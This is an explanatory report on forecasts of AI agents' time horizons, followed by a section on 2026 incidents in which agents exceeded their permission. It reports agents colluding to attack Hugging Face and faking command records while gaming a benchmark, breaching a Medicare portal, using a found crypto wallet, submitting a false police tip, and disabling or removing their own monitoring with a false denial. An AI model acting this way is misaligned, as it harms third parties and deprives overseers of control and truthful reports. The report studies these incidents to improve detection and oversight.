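Early data can't determine the ceiling, because a logistic curve slows only in proportion to H ÷ L, the share of the ceiling that the horizon has already reached. With a horizon of 16 hours, a ceiling of 1,000 hours slows growth by 1.6%. The table starts from a 16-hour horizon in April 2026, with D set to 129 days.

| Ceiling | Doubling time in April 2026 | Horizon at the end of 2027 | Horizon at the end of 2029 |
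|---|---|---|---|
| None | 129 days | 480 hours | 24,000 hours |
| 10,000 hours | 129 days | 460 hours | 7,100 hours |
| 1,000 hours | 131 days | 330 hours | 960 hours |

METR's confidence interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which is too wide to detect a difference of two days. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours, the doubling time wouldn't exceed 161 days until the horizon reached about 200 hours, but METR's original suite can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's chart therefore can't rule out a ceiling that would change the forecast for 2029 by a factor of 25. Forecasters who expect a ceiling need another reason to expect one, such as a limit on computing.

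### From 16 hours to the end of 2027

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, 633 days before the end of 2027. The model had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The table extends that horizon to the end of 2027 using three doubling times: METR's original seven months, one within two days of METR's estimate for models since 2023, and METR's estimate for models since 2024.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 633 days | Horizon at the end of 2027 | In 40-hour weeks |
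|---|---|---|---|
| 213 days | 3.0 | about 125 hours | 3 |
| 129 days | 4.9 | about 480 hours | 12 |
| 89 days | 7.1 | about 2,200 hours | 55 |

The starting point is uncertain too, since METR's interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. With a doubling time of 129 days, the low end gives about 255 hours at the end of 2027 and the high end about 1,650. This 6.5-fold range is smaller than the 18-fold range from the doubling times, so the growth rate matters more.

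For shorter forecasts, the starting interval matters more than the growth rate. This holds for about the first 13 months, until late May 2027, after which the growth rate matters more. A better measurement of today's agents would therefore help a lot with a forecast for spring 2027 but much less with one for 2029.

If the first doubling takes 129 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the projected horizon is about 1,350 hours. All these projections are for 50% horizons on tasks like METR's, and OpenAI's records suggest that horizons on real requests are much shorter.

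### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures of AI capability. The measures were an index of maths benchmarks, METR's 50% horizon on a logarithmic scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and WeirdML, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working machine-learning code. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, y = a + b ÷ (t₀ − t), which goes to infinity on the date t₀.

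A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI scored the curves on their predictions. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date and measured the curve's errors over the next six months. Then it added one more observation and repeated the process. It also checked whether removing a little of the data would change which curve predicted best.

On three of the four measures, progress sped up rather than following a single straight line from 2023 onward. The best predictor across those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models (which produce intermediate reasoning before they answer) and one for all other models. Reasoning models jumped to a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

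For METR's horizon, this comparison slightly favours two exponential trends with a break between them over growth that keeps getting faster. Several curves that keep accelerating also predicted well, and Epoch AI said it couldn't pin down a precise growth rate. None of the eight models was a logistic curve, and most of the curved ones could only bend upwards. The comparison was a good test for past acceleration, but it provides little evidence about a future slowdown.

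WeirdML was the only one of the four measures that a single straight line fitted best. It gives models no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their recent training on that kind of work. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break in the trend. The other three measures mostly cover programming and maths, so the speed-up may be smaller elsewhere.

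In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) suspects that the tests produced some of the acceleration. Roughly the easiest quarter of METR's tasks are single software actions, and most of the rest require many actions in a row. If a model's success rate on each action rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on ten-action tasks rises from 35% to 60%. So when models moved on from short tasks to long ones, around 2024, measured progress would have accelerated even if the models had been improving at a constant rate.

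Epoch AI's index could have a similar problem. Many new tests of maths, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time, and Lewis finds that they separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as older tests. WeirdML, a single test and so unaffected by such a change, showed no acceleration. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would fit the same data.

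Forecasts depend on what caused the bend. If it was a new way of training, progress may slow down again once companies have exhausted the gains from it. If it was the tests, there was no temporary boost to lose, and horizons could keep growing at the recent rate.

### Hours are not units of capability

Lewis's broader objection is that AI capability has no natural scale. An extra hour of time horizon may not mean the same gain in capability each time, whereas an extra degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Lewis gives the horizons of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 as 293 and 719 minutes. If minutes measured capability, one version update would have added more capability than the entire history of AI before it, which few people would accept.

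The same results can look quite ordinary when expressed as scores, because each additional 6 percentage points on METR's suite corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon. Models that gain points at a steady rate therefore have exponentially growing horizons. Lewis thinks this is largely because the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A doctoral exam question in maths might take a graduate student an afternoon and an educated amateur weeks of study, but we wouldn't usually say that the student is a hundred times better at maths.

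This objection is strong against the claim that AI becomes "twice as capable" every four months. It is weaker against a forecast of the horizons themselves, because whether agents will complete half of METR-style 480-hour tasks at the end of 2027 does not depend on the scale used.

Problems arise when forecasters treat the horizon as a measure of something else, such as economic usefulness. Lewis points out that horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while AI's effect on programmers' speed in METR's studies went from roughly −20% to, with many caveats, +20%. Lewis recommends arguing about specific outcomes where possible and considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress. For autonomy, the equivalent would be forecasting how often people step in, or what agents are allowed to do without approval.

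### Toby Ord's half-life

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model of why agents fail on longer tasks. An agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then declines like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon H as its half-life:

chance of success = 2^(−t ÷ H)

Here t is how long the task takes a person. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 50% becomes 25%. METR's curve has a different shape. The table compares the two, with METR's steepness k set to 0.6, roughly the value for Opus 4.6.

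| Task length | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the horizon | 93% | 80% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% |
| 2 times the horizon | 25% | 40% |
| 4 times the horizon | 6% | 30% |
| 10 times the horizon | 0.1% | 20% |

Ord's model predicts higher success rates than METR's curve on tasks much shorter than an agent's 50% horizon, and much lower rates on tasks much longer than it. To complete a one-hour task 99% of the time, an agent would need a 50% horizon of 69 hours under Ord's model and about 2,100 hours under METR's curve. For a task ten times as long as the agent's horizon, Ord's model predicts success about once in a thousand attempts, while METR's curve predicts one in five.

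METR's later results allow a rough check of Ord's model, which assumes a constant failure rate. If that assumption holds, an agent's 80% horizon should be 32% as long as its 50% horizon. The model therefore predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5, which had one of 25 minutes. It predicts nearly 4 hours for Opus 4.6, compared with an actual figure of about 70 minutes, and just over 5 hours for Mythos Preview, compared with about 4 hours. All three agents failed on shorter tasks more often than the model predicts.

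A single failure rate is also hard to reconcile with GPT-5's results on tasks near its horizon. GPT-5 passed all six runs on about a third of these tasks, but it would have done so on fewer than 2% if each run had a 50% chance of success on every task.

A constant failure rate could still be right within each kind of task. Suppose an agent's half-life is one hour on half of all tasks and 100 hours on the other half. It would succeed on about 47% of ten-hour tasks and 44% of 20-hour tasks. The average barely falls because the agent already fails nearly all the ten-hour tasks in the first half. So Ord's constant failure rate may describe how an agent fails on tasks of one kind, but it can't reliably extrapolate a benchmark average to longer tasks.

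Under the model, an agent with a 16-hour half-life has about a 4% chance of a fatal mistake per hour of task time. That chance would have to fall to 0.14% to meet the projection of 480 hours, and to 0.03% to meet the projection of 2,200 hours.

### What could slow the trend

Companies have sustained progress partly by using more compute, and they can't raise spending at the same rate indefinitely. If growth in compute accounts for half the doublings and better algorithms for the other half, then a halt in compute growth would lengthen the doubling time from 129 days to 258 and lower the projection for the end of 2027 from 480 hours to about 88. A complete halt is unlikely, but a partial slowdown could still lower the projection considerably.

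In spring 2026, Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of computing had risen 30% in four months, after years of falling by about 30% a year. Higher prices limit how long people can afford to run agents, so a computing shortage could limit how autonomously agents act in practice, even if models keep improving.

METR saw no major obstacle in compute, data or algorithms that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, according to Infobae. METR wasn't confident of this, because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during its investigation.

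Companies may also run out of gains that they can make only once. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold, without buying more chips, by raising the share to half. After that, reinforcement learning can't grow much faster than the company's total compute. If this kind of expansion explains the fast growth since 2024, horizons might go back to doubling every seven months.

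Todd suggests a similar explanation for Mythos Preview. It costs about five times as much to use as its predecessor, so Anthropic may have made the model about five times larger. That would have brought later progress forward, and no company can repeat a fivefold increase every few months.

### What could speed it up

Many forecasters expect horizons to grow faster than exponentially because agents will get better at planning and correcting their mistakes. As Todd describes the argument, an agent with the general skills to finish tasks that take several weeks should also be able to finish tasks that take several months.

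In Ord's model, when an agent already repairs most of its mistakes, small improvements in its repair rate can multiply its time horizon. Suppose an agent notices and repairs 90% of the mistakes that would otherwise ruin its work. Raising that rate to 95% halves the number of fatal mistakes and doubles the horizon. Raising it to 99% makes the horizon ten times as long as it was at 90%.

A reader of Todd's article objected that people don't develop this way. A junior programmer who can finish a major feature in a few weeks can't necessarily lead a project with a million lines of code for several years. Long projects require knowledge and judgment that a short task may never test. This is a good reason to doubt that one general skill is enough, although an agent might still acquire the other skills.

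Cotra gives a different reason for rapid growth, which is that very long tasks may mostly consist of shorter ones. A one-hour debugging job would be nearly impossible to split between several people, but a month-long software project is much easier to divide, and almost anything that takes years has milestones and a team. If agents could reliably finish 80-hour tasks, some could manage a bigger project and assign pieces of it to others.

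Cotra doesn't expect dividing up long projects to work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. A colleague at METR has suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead of how long one person would need working alone. The two times are nearly the same for a one-hour bug but could differ enormously for a year-long project. Horizons measured in one person's time might therefore rise sharply without a comparable improvement in the agents.

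AI could also speed up the research that improves it. Todd estimates that if AI makes researchers 1.6 times as productive, overall progress becomes only about 1.2 times as fast, since research also needs computing. METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic was about 1.9 times as fast as before. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The speed-up will grow from here only if better AI helps research faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

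### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has tried to combine many of these mechanisms in one model. The model forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. This milestone concerns what agents can handle, and people could still choose what to build after it is reached.

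The model used to depend on METR's time horizons, but the group came to see two large problems with this. It isn't clear what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagree strongly about how much faster than exponential the growth will be. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing the parameter for this growth could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049.

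In August 2026 the group added two alternatives. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which gets the most weight, extrapolates coding uplift, or how many times faster engineers work with AI. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the model tracks uplift minus 1. In the simplest version, that quantity grows exponentially:

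months to Automated Coder = D × log₂((U − 1) ÷ (u − 1))

Here u is the current uplift, U is the uplift at which AI counts as an Automated Coder, and D is the doubling time in months. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, estimates a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. The table shows the date these estimates give and the effect of changing one at a time.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated Coder arrives |
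|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | spring 2030 |

Changing the target matters less. A target of 32, the full model's median, delays the first result by less than four months.

The current uplift is very hard to measure. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average uplift of 4, while a METR study of programmers found between 1.04 and 1.2. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the study's raw results were probably too low, because some programmers declined to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. Many also ran several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

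Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the same person chose the parameters for all three and the group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved a lot. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, forecast that AI would code autonomously in 2027. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the group now expected this in the early 2030s. A few months later, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August forecasts were slightly earlier again.

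METR's November report on Anthropic then prompted another update towards shorter timelines, which thezvi discusses in *Quickly, There's No Time*. thezvi disagrees with the AI Futures Project, putting the chance that AI fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Revising a forecast in response to new evidence is sensible, but these revisions suggest that any one of the group's dates could easily be wrong by a couple of years.

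The group's members disagree with each other too. A reader commenting on the August post, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), noticed that the predictions of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland were no closer together than before. By then, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work was less than two and a half years away. The forecasts assume that companies move as fast as technically feasible, so a pause or a new law would make the real dates later.

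METR's simpler model, published in February 2026 before Mythos Preview, has 8 parameters instead of 33. It predicts a later date, with AI automating 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. The date is later partly because automating research takes more than automating programming. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from around 15%.

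Greenblatt expected 50% time horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. METR's ordinary trend, with a doubling time of 129 days, gives about 68 hours for the same date. Forecasts of the time horizon can therefore differ by a factor of a hundred or more depending on which software tasks they cover.

### How forecasters have done

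Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated the pace of progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have worked pretty well.

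| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the maths benchmark FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
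| AI solves a famous open maths problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast and slow trends. He also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise. If a score grows exponentially, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so scores on a benchmark can stay very low for years and then become high within months.

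*AI 2027* was one of the more accurate forecasts, though it mostly predicted faster progress than has occurred. The AI Futures Project estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

Forecasts for a single year look more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the math test FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For the computer-use test OSWorld, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on a cybersecurity test, where forecasters underestimated progress by 20 percentage points.

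These forecasters expected higher FrontierMath scores by the end of 2025 than Todd, writing that August, expected by the end of 2026. So the record depends a lot on the forecaster. The errors in Epoch AI's comparison were smaller than Todd's, but the large ones were in the same direction.

Predictions that convert one measure into another deserve extra caution. In spring 2026, before METR had tested Mythos Preview, Todd used the correlation between Anthropic's capability index and time horizons to predict that the model's 80% horizon would be about 6 hours. The measured horizon was about 4 hours.

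A careful forecast by Cotra became outdated in less than two months. On January 14, 2026, she predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 15 hours as her 20th percentile and 40 as her 80th. METR then tested Opus 4.6. By her count, the suite had 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, and the agent solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. By early March, she expected the horizon to exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

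Cotra's new forecast has the time horizon growing from 16 hours in April to 100 hours by December 31. That requires a doubling time of about 101 days, which is between METR's estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024. The forecast is plausible, but it may never be clearly scored because, as Cotra warned at the time, METR might struggle to build tasks long enough to check it.

Her other January forecasts cover a wider range of work. In each of five areas, she chose one task she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of 2026 and one she gave about a 20% chance. She scored them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), with help from two AI models.

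| Area | Task with an 80% chance | Status in August | Task with a 20% chance | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a practised top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a film fit for a festival | Not done |
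| Game design | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
| Maths | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Done in spirit |

Cotra's probabilities implied about four successes in the easier column and one in the harder column by December. By mid-August there had already been about three in the easier column and one in the harder. She judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, though she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

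AI progress in maths was far ahead of Cotra's forecasts, while progress in logistics was only roughly on schedule. She expects reliability and judgment to be the obstacles in tasks like organising a wedding, where an agent has to negotiate with vendors for months and a single bad booking can ruin the day. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

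## Incident reports on agents that exceeded their permission

Agents sometimes act with more autonomy than people granted them. OpenAI and Anthropic described a series of such cases in 2026, mostly from their own training and testing. We can't infer from the reports how often this happens, but unlike capability tests, they include dates that show how long people took to notice.

### The Hugging Face break-in

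In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a piece of software using one specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but hundreds of them worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They found that about 1,200 agents had turned a shared store of software packages into a message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

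The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the test. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the permitted flaw, and agents given impossible tasks looked for another way to pass. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and believed the scorer would check the record of their work and reject answers obtained by methods that weren't allowed. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

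Agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the shared effort to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part.

### What appears only in large groups

Some of this behavior required more than one agent. Agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task but would help the others understand the scorer. Some looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. One coordinator sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

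Running many agents also makes rare behaviour likely to occur at least once. Suppose one agent in 10,000 (an invented figure) would think of starting a message board. A test of 100 agents would have about a 1% chance of including such an agent, while a run of 30,000 would have about a 95% chance. Once the board exists, agents that would never have started one can join it. A company that tests its agents singly, or a few dozen at a time, could therefore miss this behaviour.

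It's less clear how much more the agents could do as a group than alone. The investigators believe the group reached several milestones a single agent couldn't have, but they would need more experiments to be sure. The group never found the general-purpose cheat it was looking for. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. If that training explains why they helped, the same number of agents with different training might have behaved quite differently.

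The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigation team used about $400,000 of free credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest on an unreleased research model. The team caught a number of errors in the analysis and couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them.

The transcripts weren't fully reliable either. In about 7% of them, agents had faked the record of at least one command, although every case the team found looked like a small test. But agents didn't seem to try to disguise their written reasoning. This gives some support to OpenAI's later decision to devote more computing power to monitoring its models' written reasoning, at least while that reasoning remains this open.

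### A pause that didn't prevent it

OpenAI had a warning a week before the attack. On July 4, agents used the package store so heavily that it went down. OpenAI investigated, paused some evaluations and fixed the flaw that had given agents control of the store. It also replaced the store with a clean copy, which wiped an earlier message board. OpenAI approved a restart on July 7. By the following afternoon, agents were communicating again.

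The pause gave engineers time to fix the flaw they knew about, but it didn't change what led the agents to look for other flaws. Many still had impossible tasks and a strong tendency to keep trying.

Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained and someone had alerted the FBI. According to OpenAI's account, which Wijk and colleagues did not investigate, agents compromised more of the company's infrastructure between July 13 and July 19. OpenAI first disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

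### The Medicare portal

During an internal test, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website while working on an ordinary research question about public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents tabled in parliament. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one government body and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It bypassed the portal's restrictions, read non-public files and created a small test file on the server.

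OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing past agent runs. It emailed the Australian agency on September 10, at an address meant for tips from the public. Staff at the agency saw the email almost 36 hours later, and another week passed before the prime minister's office heard about it.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay but also ordered an investigation into why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Neither the organisation running the agent nor the one running the website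 noticed the breach at the time.

### The false police tip

On July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in and submitted the tip form, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched a description.

The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. So whether the model exceeded its permission depends on whether a false tip about a murder counts as destructive. Anthropic clearly didn't want the model to submit one, and a person approving each submission would probably have stopped it.

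Anthropic found the submission on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The tip had gone to spam, so no homicide investigator saw it. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so agents less capable than the best available can cause this kind of incident.

### Two agents that weakened their monitoring

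On October 20, OpenAI described two cases from its own coding work in which agents weakened the system that monitors them for misbehaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) explains that both agents treated routine instructions as permission.

In the first case, on October 3, a researcher asked an agent to turn staff feedback from Slack into test tasks and told it not to post any messages. When the monitor stalled, the agent first decided that the ban on posting didn't apply to safety alerts. Its subagent agreed and warned against silencing them. The agent then reversed its decision and ordered the subagent to suppress the alerts. The monitor kept recording its findings, but no person received them.

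In the second incident, on October 6, another agent had warned the main agent never to disable the monitor. When the main agent delegated copying some code to a subagent, it told the subagent to keep monitoring "as appropriate" to the original code, and both agents read this as permission to leave the monitor out. The main agent reported that the work was finished. When the user asked directly whether it had removed the monitor, it said no.

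In both cases the problem grew as work passed between agents. A warning from another agent didn't help either time, which is a reason not to treat a check by an agent as equivalent to a check by a person. OpenAI has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour. It is testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring in particular or don't understand why monitoring matters.

### How long detection took

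The next table adds two disclosures. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an agent that paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online, after reasoning that the money was "effectively abandoned". Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

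| Incident | Happened | Detected | Disclosed | Known harm | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | June 19 | By August 12 | To the government September 10, to the public September 23 | Access to non-public files, but no patient records found | OpenAI |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | June 26 | September | October | Unauthorised payment | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | By July 13 | July 21, by OpenAI | Access to private databases and code | Hugging Face |
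| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | To police October 7, to the public October 9 | False report, which went to spam | Anthropic |
| Three organisations' systems | | | July 30 | Unauthorised access | Anthropic |
| Suppressed alerts | October 3 | October 3 | October 20 | Staff didn't receive safety alerts | OpenAI |
| Removed monitor | October 6 | October 6 | October 20 | Code without its monitor, and a false denial | OpenAI |

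Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) gives the detection dates for the last two. Detection took up to 54 days for the Medicare breach and 72 days for the police tip, but less than a day for each of the October cases.

Some of this apparent improvement may be real, since OpenAI had extended its monitoring in the meantime. But the October agents were doing coding work for staff who could ask them questions, whereas the Medicare agent was one of a huge number of automated test runs. The table also can't yet include October incidents that take a long time to detect. An incident on October 6 that took 72 days to find wouldn't come to light until December 17.

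Even same-day detection may be too slow. At Hugging Face, agents reached a large part of the company's infrastructure within about a day of their first successful attack. OpenAI's systems didn't automatically stop either of the October runs, and neither received the severity rating that immediately alerts OpenAI's security team.

### Why 19 cases aren't a trend

By October 16, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases, not counting the two monitoring cases. Most dated from May or June, and the earliest was from January. The data are not enough to conclude that misbehaviour peaked in early summer and then declined, even though a chart of these cases by month would show that pattern.

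OpenAI's use of agents was growing quickly over this period, so the number of incidents could have risen even if the rate per run fell. The late-summer decline could also be due to slow detection. In October, OpenAI disclosed four cases from June, three of which it hadn't learned of until August or September, and it may not have found some later cases.

OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki site in the spring, but the company confirmed this only after Reuters broke the story (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's explanation was that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. In early September, shortly after confirming the takeover, OpenAI acknowledged in a statement that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour (Engadget, *OpenAI responds after report exposed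 another incident*).

Under the framework that OpenAI published on September 16, a case no longer has to involve harm or belong to a pattern to be reported (Khaleej Times, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency*, 2026). This change should produce more reports even if agents behave as before. The framework sets reporting targets of 6 business days for simple cases and 12 for those needing a little more work, but no fixed deadline for complex ones (Gulf News, *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). The most serious incidents may therefore be reported last. The first six reports left out the Medicare breach, although OpenAI had known about it for at least a month.

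The biggest gap is the number of agent runs. OpenAI has said only that the review that found the Medicare breach covered "billions" of them. If all 19 cases had come from two billion runs, the rate would be about one in 100 million, but outsiders don't know the number of runs or how many of the 19 cases came from that review. The number of cases is also unclear, since the Hugging Face break-in could count as one incident or 700. OpenAI warns that its reports aren't evidence of how often misalignment occurs, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

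METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* combines companies' reports and lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception. The catalogue is useful for studying how agents misbehave, but a company that looks hard for incidents and publishes them will still appear in it more often than one that does neither.

### What a usable incident rate would need

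Anthropic has come closer to publishing a rate. It found its three cases of unauthorised access in a review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity evaluations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). That is about one in 47,000, but with only three cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly one in 230,000 to one in 16,000. If a second review of the same size found six cases, the difference could easily be chance.

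The figure also doesn't apply to ordinary use, because it comes from hacking tests in which a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. An agent without a connection had little opportunity to harm anyone, so including many runs of that kind would make the rate look reassuringly low. A useful rate would count only runs in which the agent had the access it needed to exceed its permission, with separate figures for training, testing, internal work and customers' use.

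It would also have to allow for incidents that the search misses:

incident rate = incidents found ÷ (runs searched × share of incidents the search catches)

Suppose a company searches a million runs with a monitor that catches 40% of incidents and finds 12, for an estimated rate of 30 per million. The next quarter, it searches another million runs with a better monitor that catches 80%, and finds 18. The count has risen by half, but the estimated rate has fallen to 22.5 per million. The company could estimate the share its monitor catches by planting staged incidents in its records, as Anthropic did when it planted dangerous commands among its testers' permission requests.

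Companies would also have to keep definitions fixed, including how to count a group of agents acting together. They would need to date each incident by when it happened and revise old figures when they discovered earlier incidents. If these conditions were met, a quarterly incident rate published alongside detection delays would be informative. Companies would have to publish how many runs they searched, but they wouldn't have to reveal how their models work.

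### What the companies changed, and the cost

OpenAI has blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, and now monitors all of its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic for misalignment. Forlini describes one reason for OpenAI to improve its grading of training runs as well. An agent bypassed a government website's access controls to download 24 years of hospital data, and the automated grader marked some of the agent's answers correct. An agent rewarded in training for answers obtained that way may learn to bypass access controls again.

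After the October cases, OpenAI set its automated reviewer, which is mandatory for all internal Codex use, to block attempts to disable monitoring. It also plans to terminate any job that lacks the required monitoring. Agents had launched new jobs with monitoring turned off several times, so OpenAI was monitoring the agents but not those jobs.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of its cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, and is changing Claude's training to make this less likely. Anthropic has also built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. When it finds one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security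 efforts*. UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* reports that Anthropic's new tools blocked all the unwanted actions when it repeated the tests. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Anthropic already knew what those actions were.

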